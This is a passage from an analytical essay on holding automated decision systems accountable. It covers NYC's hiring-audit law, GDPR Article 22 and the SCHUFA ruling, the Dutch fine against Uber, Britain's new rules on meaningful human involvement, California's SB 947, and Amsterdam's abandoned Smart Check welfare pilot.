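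The prescribed measure can miss bias too. For tools that score candidates, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, which gives a ratio of 1, meaning equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33. The auditor would have to use the employer's actual cut-off to detect this gap.

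The city did little to catch any of this. In December 2025, the State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

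Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller to the hotline was told to take the complaint to the employer. They work for DCI, a company that sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's. They also report that researchers had already identified the 32 companies as having published an audit, so the review left out employers that had published nothing.

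The department answered that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations before receiving complaints, or to study why it received so few. The first refusal matters more, because candidates who never learn that software rejected them can't complain. *Null Compliance* had said the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows it to do so.

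The department may now be more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the department has more money, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to lead consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### Who pays, picks and checks the auditor

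Under Local Law 144, the employer picks and pays its auditor. The auditor can't have any other financial stake in the company, but it still wants to be hired again the next year. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, almost all by the same auditor. They also describe an auditor that stated whether tools had "passed" its tests, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Outsiders can't tell from this record whether the tools were good, the auditor was lenient, or clients didn't publish the audits they failed.

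The employer may not be able to give the auditor what they need, because most employers rent their tools and the vendor keeps the model and its training data. The city regulates employers within its borders but has little power over a software company elsewhere.

Financial auditing offers a partial model. In the United States, a public board sets common standards for registered auditors, and federal law restricts their conflicts of interest. According to Casper and colleagues' summary, Raji and colleagues find AI audits weak in scope, independence, access, professionalism and the disclosure of methods and results. Raji and colleagues and Costanza-Chock and colleagues have both proposed accrediting auditors. Accreditation would help most with professionalism, since an auditor that tested a tool on random numbers could lose its accreditation. It would do less to make auditors independent, because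 they would still rely on their clients for income. It could also shrink an already small market. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports.

A more direct remedy for the conflict of interest is to stop the company under audit from choosing its auditor. The lender could pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the regulator could assign an accredited auditor from a list. The auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing the lender. This would take longer to set up than a private contract, and the regulator would need enough expertise to match auditors with systems.

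Independent researchers need legal protection as well as access. If a researcher tests a lender by submitting invented loan applications, the lender could accuse them of fraud or of breaking its terms of use. The law could protect researchers who follow agreed rules, such as withdrawing each application before the lender pays out, while still letting lenders act against real fraud.

Companies ask for protection too, because a published audit can be used as evidence against them in a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered employers a "safe harbor", a promise not to hold such audits against them. Full immunity would encourage publication but would leave rejected candidates without a remedy for the discrimination an audit revealed. A reasonable compromise might protect an employer from penalties for a few months while it fixes the fault, without blocking claims by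 people its hiring tool has already harmed.

Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of all audits, in a standard format and with old versions preserved, because some companies had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. An archive would let researchers compare auditors, but they would still have to trust the published numbers. If the law required auditors to keep the original data, the regulator could check those numbers by redoing a random tenth of the audits each year. An auditor with ten clients would have a 65% chance of having at least one audit repeated in a given year.

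## Regulators and courts: judging whether a person really took part

A regulator can demand records from a lender, fine it and order it to change how it makes decisions, and a court can overturn a decision or award damages. To do this, they need to know how the lender made its decisions, which they can't learn from an explanation of one outcome. The refused applicant's shares of −6, −4 and −8 would be the same whether the loan officer spent ten minutes on the file or never opened it.

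Whether a person really took part matters because several laws give people more protection when a machine decided alone. The usual test is meaningful human involvement, meaning that a person, and not only a machine, took the decision. To apply it, a regulator must find out what the officer saw, how long they had, what they were allowed to change and what they did. A written procedure requiring officers to review every refusal shows only what the lender intended. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, an article from a company that sells privacy software, suggests looking at how often reviewers depart from the tool's recommendation, how long they spend on each case, and whether they get into trouble for overriding it.

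### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Regulators treat this as a ban, so it applies even if nobody objects. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

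The word "solely" leaves room for a credit agency to argue that it only calculates scores and the bank decides. The Court of Justice rejected much of this argument in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). A woman had been refused a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she considered false. SCHUFA disclosed her score and broadly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the businesses receiving its scores made the decisions.

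The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. On a narrower reading of "decision", the agency would have had no duty to explain because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank usually couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

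Suppose an outside agency had calculated the applicant's 44 points and the lender refused nearly everyone below 50. The agency would have made a decision under Article 22, even though the lender wrote the refusal letter. The credit check in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* had the same structure.

The Court gave no figure for "strongly". A lender that refuses 97% of applicants who score below 50 clearly relies on the score, but if it refuses 70%, a regulator would have to find out why officers approved the other 30%. The case also concerned a score that one company sends to another. The ruling could easily be extended to an officer who always follows the lender's own score, but the Court didn't have to decide that.

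Regulators and courts have continued to apply Article 22 to credit checks. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

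### The Uber case

The best-known case under Article 22 began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to fines of 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

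In the third decision, dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later, the authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the authority, permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

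The authority found that these decisions broke the ban on fully automated decisions because there was, in the CNIL's words, a "complete absence of human intervention". It also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the decisions. In October, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, published a summary titled *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to the summary, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and no court has issued a final decision yet.

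Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company also said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

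Good records could settle the dispute over whether anyone at Uber reviewed the permanent deactivations. The explanation "Your rating was too low" would be true whether or not anyone had looked at the case. A log showing who reviewed each of those 126 accounts, when, and what they read would be much stronger evidence of human review.

Uber's point about short suspensions has some merit, because Article 22 covers only significant effects, and losing an hour's work is less serious than losing a month's. Letting drivers dispute a suspension afterwards is a weaker defence, since they have already lost income. The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud.

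The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover more than the number of drivers. The authority calculated it as a fraction of the company's 2025 turnover, which PPC Land puts at about 44.5 billion euros. The fine is about 1.85% of that, less than half the legal maximum of 4%. None of it compensates the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

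### Britain's change from prohibition to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, including the ban in Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026. British companies may now leave significant decisions entirely to software in most cases, if they protect the people concerned.

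Article 22A defines an automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the company must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

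The loan formula uses no sensitive data, so a British lender could refuse the applicant automatically without asking for consent or showing that automation was necessary. It would only have to provide the safeguards. Under these rules, Uber might also have been allowed to suspend drivers automatically if it had told them properly and given them access to someone who could restore their accounts.

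The EU may take a smaller step in the same direction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions for automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the new text would state that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier to claim that an automated decision is necessary for a contract. A lender with ten loan officers has trouble claiming that now, because the officers could decide. The change was still a proposal in August 2026.

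### Five criteria and 400 refusals a day

Under the new British rules, an applicant's rights depend on whether an officer's involvement is meaningful. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that the British regulator updated on 31 March, lists five criteria for judging this. The guidance seems not to be final, because ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on the subject. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the regulator was collecting evidence on AI agents for that code until late November.

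Suppose one loan officer confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each.

| What the person should do or have | The officer's situation | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Sees each refusal before the letter goes out, but only for 72 seconds | Doubtful |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Can refer the case upwards | Only if the manager reads referrals |
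| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Can't approve a loan | No |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knows the formula and has a list of banks that have sent false reports | Yes |
| Take account of the relevant data and factors | Sees "1 late payment" and has no time to ask the bank about it | Rarely |

The credit manager can change a decision, but sees only the files that officers refer. Only an officer, who can't change the decision, has looked at the rest. The lender would find it hard to argue that the officer and manager together give those files a meaningful review.

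Giving the officer authority to approve loans would meet the third criterion but wouldn't give the officer more time, which the draft doesn't list as a separate criterion. If a proper check takes 16 minutes, the officer can check 30 refusals a day, leaving 370 that nobody has really reviewed.

A regulator could check this using the lender's own figures. Suppose, as earlier, that 2% of refusals result only from a false late payment. The officer would see about eight such refusals a day, or 160 in a month of 20 working days. An officer who noticed even one in ten would refer 16 files a month. If the log contains no referrals, the officer is probably just clicking through the files without reviewing them.

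The draft also rules out spot checks as a substitute, because the person has to apply the criteria to every decision. This conflicts with the best advice on reducing errors, which is to give officers only the cases most likely to be wrong. A lender that follows that advice is making automated decisions about everyone else. In Britain, it can admit this and offer those people the safeguards, but in the EU it would need one of the exceptions, so it has a stronger reason to pretend that someone reviews every file.

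Openly automating the other 370 refusals has a drawback too. If seven of them are wrong and only a tenth of the people wrongly refused complain, the lender will usually correct at most one that day.

Neither designing the system nor typing in the data counts as human involvement. Simple rules can fall outside the test. In the ICO's example, a business decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the rest, so a person made the decision in advance. The lender probably couldn't make the same argument about its formula, even though people chose the weights and the pass mark, because the formula evaluates personal information and the ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among decisions with significant effects.

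### Corroboration in California

California has chosen a different test for discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

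The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output. The law therefore covers systems that only recommend a dismissal, if the employer relies primarily on them. Employees can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

Its best feature may be that it shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system to discipline a worker, the employer has to show either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This shift makes sense because an employee could hardly prove that a manager never read a file, and the employer can easily keep a record of the manager reading it.

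But the reviewer may corroborate the output using the same data that produced it. Suppose the lender monitors its own loan officers with software, which recommends dismissing one for handling too few files. A manager who checks the log will find that the officer did handle few files, and will confirm the recommendation. The log wouldn't show that the officer was slow because they rang banks about late payments. To find that out, the manager would have to read some of the officer's work or ask the officer. The law allows such evidence but doesn't require it.

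SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) makes the same objection, citing a 2018 letter by a lawyer for Amazon. According to the letter, Amazon's system generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system, which may have been true but doesn't show how often they did or what they looked at.

The penalty is only $500 per violation. If a careful review costs the employer $100 in staff time, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is more than one in five. The risk of a lawsuit changes this somewhat, since a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. But only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the legislature removed workers' right to sue, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

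It also narrowed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", which is what Uber did to its drivers. A driver who loses access to an app may therefore have no protection under this law.

### The English duty to make inquiries

English public law has an older rule, the duty of inquiry, which applies whether or not a machine took part in the decision. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977), the House of Lords considered whether a minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* calls this duty "a long-recognised part of public law".

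The duty binds only public bodies, so an applicant couldn't rely on it against a private lender. But a council might use the same formula for emergency loans to residents. If an official refused a loan because of the late payment without reading the bank statement in the file, a court could find that the council hadn't made reasonable inquiries, even if the official had full authority and had thought about the case for an hour.

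The duty of inquiry helps with a gap in Britain's new rules. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the Article 22C safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced the result. The duty still applies to such decisions when an official makes them. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns in *AI in local decision making* that councils may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its main inputs came from or how good they are. A council that buys a score from a vendor and knows nothing about the data behind it could have this problem.

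Courts usually let a public body decide how much to investigate and step in only if no reasonable body would have considered its inquiries sufficient. An official who sees a late payment on a credit report and has no reason to doubt it may have done enough. A successful claimant normally gets a new decision, which can be another refusal. Claimants have to bring the case quickly, usually within three months, and pay for a lawyer.

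| Law | Decisions it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing, including scores that others rely on heavily | An exception to the ban, usually with safeguards |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Four safeguards, with tighter limits on sensitive data |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroboration by a person when the employer relies primarily on a system |
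| English duty of inquiry | Decisions by public bodies, with or without software | Reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information |

### Token signatures

Applicants can lose rights when a person signs off on a decision, even if the signature has no effect on the outcome. The British lender's applicants get the four safeguards if it refuses loans automatically, but not if it pays someone to confirm each refusal and persuades the regulator that this person's involvement is meaningful. According to SmarterArticles, the researcher Ben Wagner called this arrangement "quasi-automation" in 2019 and warned that rules for purely automated decisions don't apply when people rubber-stamp the decisions.

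Companies already have an incentive to describe their systems as advisory. In ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, only 1% of British businesses reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that automated decisions are rare because people stay involved, but the label alone doesn't show this. The assessment also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but organisations may mean very different things by "checking".

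Regulators can check whether the person who signed off on a decision took part in making it. In 2025, the Dutch authority proposed in draft guidance that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. But override rates are weak evidence of whether reviewers do this. A low rate may only mean that the system is accurate, and if regulators judged lenders by their override rates, a lender could tell its officers to reverse 2% of refusals whether or not they were wrong.

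Results from the planted test files described earlier would be harder to fake. If a lender gives an officer 400 invented refusals, including 20 that cite a late payment the file shows to be false, an officer who flags 2% at random will flag eight files and probably none of those 20. An officer who finds 15 of the 20 must have been reading the files. A regulator could ask for these results along with the logs, or supply the test files itself so that the lender can't warn its staff.

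### Advice that people follow

The ICO's five criteria can establish who made a decision, but not whether it was accurate or fair. A reviewer can take a real part in decisions and still make them worse, like the one in the earlier example who added more errors than they corrected. That reviewer could meet all five criteria, and the people wrongly refused would then have no right to the Article 22C safeguards.

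The involvement test is therefore a poor basis for deciding who may contest a refusal. An applicant refused over a falsely recorded late payment needs the reason, the source of the record and someone who can correct it, whether a machine or an officer relied on the record. The EU AI Act's right to an explanation and Colorado's new law both cover decisions in which a person had the final say. Britain could likewise extend the right to contest so that it covers decisions that software materially influenced, and use the involvement test only to decide when a company may automate. This would cost institutions more, but probably not much more if few people contest decisions.

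The counterargument is that almost every office decision now involves some software, so a broad rule would produce notices that nobody reads. Covering scores and recommendations but exempting spreadsheets and calculators would reduce the problem. California's law already excludes calculators and databases from its definition of a system.

### Staff and access

Even a good test has to be enforced, which can take years. The Uber drivers waited six years from their complaint to the decision on deactivations, and the appeal will take longer. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in fines announced under the GDPR.

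Many complaints never get that far. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics threatened the ICO with legal action for "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints, and compared its new way of sorting them to a "digital bin". In July 2026, the EDPB warned that rising numbers of complaints, partly due to AI, were also stretching authorities outside the UK. Some people don't know they could complain. A survey by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands were unaware of their right to human intervention.

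The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates their work, so some people can't get redress. When a loan is refused, the data protection regulator might examine the loan officer's role and the financial regulator the formula, while each leaves the late payments to the other. The European Data Protection Board has asked the European Commission for a legal basis that would let regulators in different fields share information, which would help in such cases.

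Meaningful human involvement is easier to check than the fairness of a complex model. A regulator doesn't need a data scientist to work out that someone who issued 400 refusals in 480 minutes spent an average of 1.2 minutes on each, provided it can get the log and trust it. Cases like SCHUFA take more work because the regulator needs the credit agency's records of how it calculated the scores and each bank's records of how it used them. It may have to get these records from different countries.

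Regulators can also investigate without waiting for a complaint. On 11 November 2026, the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its joint enforcement action for 2027. National authorities that choose to take part will examine whether employers respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and whether applicants can access information about such decisions. The authorities had not yet published a common method when Privacy Track described the plan in December.

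Recruitment cases will test what counts as a decision. Privacy Track points out that a tool can determine the outcome by hiding low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the software shows a recruiter the 50 it ranks highest. The recruiter reads all 50 applications carefully, rejects the first-ranked candidate and hires the thirtieth. A person clearly took part in the decisions on those 50, but nobody looked at the other 950, and the employer's log may contain no rejections for them, only a ranking and a page the recruiter never opened. An authority that asks employers only for their rejection decisions would miss these people, so it should also ask how many applications nobody opened.

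## The public and those who speak for it

The 950 applicants whose files no recruiter opened may never learn that software ranked them. Such systems also affect people who aren't applying for anything. A lender's ten-point penalty for a late payment affects people who don't apply because they expect a refusal, and existing borrowers, who may pay more if too many others default. Rights to an explanation or a review don't cover these people because they aren't party to any decision.

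### Explanations for people nobody has refused

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from what people need to protect their interests in powerful institutions they can't realistically avoid. They have to be able to influence the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected, which Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy". People need to have this influence before the decision, so the lender would have to publish the ten-point penalty and its main reasons for it. Otherwise nobody outside the lender could judge whether the penalty is fair.

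Vredenburgh gives the example of a 2017 consultation on net neutrality by the American communications regulator. If the regulator had only asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally, many people wouldn't have understood the question. American agencies therefore publish their reasons when they propose a rule and ask for comments.

Most people have little time to study rules. A full account may be unreadable, a simple one may leave out what matters, and writing one for each reader would cost too much. Vredenburgh thinks a general description is often enough, and points to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits. The software spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits, the software counted 1,000 dollars in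 every fortnight, so they seemed to have had income while on benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could find the error in their own case without an individual explanation.

Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates for people who need help. When Indiana automated its welfare checks, people denied benefits for "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document was missing. An advocate who hears from many people can also notice patterns. Most rejected job applicants don't have a parent with legal training, as Kyle Behm did when his father, a retired lawyer, complained about personality tests used in hiring.

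Advocates who are free to the public are a good answer to the objection that people lack time and knowledge, provided someone funds them. Vredenburgh gives less support to a public vote on a private lender's rules, because people dealing with private institutions generally have a claim to have their interests considered, but not to equal influence.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that explanations are owed mainly to the political community. People who govern through algorithms need the right to do so and must follow proper procedures, and the community can't tell whether they meet these requirements unless they explain themselves. Lazar imagines a town whose software picks 100 litter wardens at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. When a warden orders someone to pick up litter, nobody can check the warden's authority, so Lazar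 argues that the attempt to grant it has failed. On this view, an unauthorised decision wrongs the whole community even if it was right for the person concerned.

The explanation would cover the rules and data, whether similar people got similar results, and who made each choice and on whose authority. It needn't describe the inside of a neural network or every decision. A "reasonably competent" citizen should be able to follow it. If publication would help people game the system, elected representatives can hear the explanation in private, although they need time and technical help too.

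Lazar has the best answer on mandate, because a community needs no special permission to ask how others govern it. But the argument applies only where an algorithm governs, and Lazar's cases include welfare offices and social media platforms. It is doubtful that one lender among many governs in this sense, but the case is stronger for a credit agency whose scores nearly every bank follows.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such right. They reject both a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained and a right to explanation based on public reason, the idea that those in power owe citizens reasons they could all accept. Lazar's argument doesn't depend on public reason, since Lazar cares more that the reasons are on record, where people can object to them.

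### Who chooses the aims

A pilot can supervise an autopilot on everyone's behalf because everyone on board wants to land safely, but people disagree about what a loan formula should achieve. Lowering the pass mark from 50 to 44 would give the refused applicant a loan, but more borrowers would default and the lender might charge everyone more. An analyst can estimate the number of extra defaults but has no special authority to decide how many are acceptable.

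Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, wants society to settle such trade-offs and then check that the system respects them. Rahwan takes seriously the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that public opinion does not "reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Lippmann thought experts should argue in terms the public could follow, and the public should then only check the use of power. Rahwan replies that experts can supply facts but can't dictate what a society should value.

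That seems right about knowledge, but it doesn't establish who may speak for society. Rahwan and colleagues collected more than 30 million answers to an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The respondents chose to take part, and nobody authorised them to decide for others. Even in a perfectly representative survey, the majority could vote to put the burdens on a minority, so surveys can inform decisions about values but can't replace legal rights.

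### Public registers

A register of algorithms, in which a government lists the systems it uses for anyone to see, requires very little of the public. Few people are likely to search it before filling in a benefit form, so its main readers are probably specialists, as with Idaho's pretrial records. That may be enough if the specialists pass on what they find.

Missing entries are a bigger problem, as New York City's incomplete list shows. An agency that expects criticism has a reason to leave out the tool that people most need to know about.

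Entries also contain only what the institution chooses to write. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register had an entry for Smart Check, an Amsterdam system for screening welfare applications. Readers could learn that the system used 15 data points, that the city had trained it on historical data and analysed it for bias, and that an employee would check the results, but they could not verify the bias analysis from the entry.

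### The citizens' juries of 2019

A citizens' jury brings together a cross-section of the public to question experts over several days and reach a conclusion. In February 2019, the ICO and a patient safety research centre commissioned two juries, partly to inform the guidance on explanations that the ICO was writing with the Alan Turing Institute. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that 451 people applied for 36 places, 18 each in Manchester and Coventry. The organisers chose jurors who roughly matched England's population and its views on automation, and paid each £500 for five days.

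According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), jurors chose between three imaginary systems in four situations. They voted as follows:

| Situation | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
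| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a stroke patient needs fast, correct treatment and can't change the facts behind the diagnosis. A rejected job applicant can use the reasons for the decision to improve or to challenge the result. Jurors also suspected that data about recruitment and crime were more likely to be biased. No juror wanted explanations in every context.

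Lazar similarly argues that unexplained medical advice can be acceptable, because trials can measure how well it works and doctors want what their patients want. Decisions about bail and loans are harder to justify without an explanation, because nobody can find out what a defendant held in jail would have done if released, and a lender's interests often differ from an applicant's.

However, the votes are a poor guide to how much accuracy a lender should give up. Jurors had to assume that a full explanation reduces accuracy by 20 percentage points, whereas the lender in the earlier example lost 0.3 points by choosing a readable model. The ICO acknowledged that some experts consider the trade-off false, and said it was meant to give jurors a clear choice. The witnesses also differed between situations. For the medical ones, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, but for the others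 they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the software rather than be subject to it.

Eighteen people is also a small group. On job applicants, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. An authority that held only one jury would have reached a different conclusion depending on the city.

Still, the juries are good evidence that ordinary people can understand these questions. The Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Coventry juror as saying, "Whereas now I feel like quite an expert." That feeling proves little, but the jurors gave sensible reasons for treating hospitals and employers differently. The time problem can be solved too, since paying all 36 jurors, including £25 each for expenses, cost £18,900.

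The juries had some influence on the ICO, which concluded that no single explanation suits every decision and proposed a list of explanation types. Its later guidance lists six. But the ICO was free to ignore the jurors. Company representatives who discussed the results found the jurors' demands fairly modest. In a discussion among data scientists and researchers, one participant worried that greater public awareness might lead more people to use their rights, which some organisations wouldn't want.

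### Gathering many cases

Campaign groups, unions and journalists can find faults in real systems, including faults that no individual could see. Rotterdam scored welfare recipients on their risk of fraud. People didn't know whether the system had flagged them, or why, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Journalists at Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the scores. They found bias against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers, and Rotterdam suspended the system, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

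Groups can also bring cases that would be too expensive for one person to take to a regulator or court, as in the drivers' complaint against Uber and the collective action against Workday. In France, campaigners are suing the national welfare authority over an algorithm that they say discriminates against disabled and low-income people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, demands in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) that any system used in consequential government decisions be explainable and open to audit. It has also sued for information about an AI experiment in Medicare. In workplaces, Vredenburgh notes, union representatives can explain managers' reasons to employees and also bargain over the rules.

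Nobody elected these groups, and they choose which cases to pursue. Complaints can show that a fault exists but not how common it is, because people without a grievance don't write in. Their lack of a mandate matters less than it would for a citizens' panel with a vote, because a court or a city still makes the decision.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When people apply for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker can pass a doubtful application to investigators, who may demand bank records or make an unannounced home visit. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save 2.4 million euros a year.

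The city chose a readable additive model that used 15 characteristics, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so any group that investigators had treated unfairly could look riskier than it was. The city's standard of fairness was that wrongful investigations should affect different groups equally.

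The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the plan, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them, did not. The council first saw the plan in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to drop age and several other characteristics. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and took no further part.

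The 3% figure supports the objection, because when a fault is rare, even a fairly accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 3% of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a system flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones, so about four in five of the people flagged would be innocent. Smart Check also looked for serious errors, which are more common than fraud, so its results were probably better than this.

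The city went ahead and tested both the model and its own caseworkers for bias, which institutions rarely do.

| Who or what flagged applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | People without Dutch nationality and men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | No difference between Dutch and other nationals |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

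The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the developers gave less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made errors, and more to those involving Western applicants. In internal tests, the corrected model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. No bias test can cover every such combination.

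Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while a person reviewed each one separately. Smart Check flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved a closer look, and its bias had returned in the opposite direction. Journalists who obtained the model through a public records request found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city hadn't checked.

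The project manager wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city estimated the cost at 500,000 euros plus 35,000 for Deloitte, or about 330 euros for each application in the pilot.

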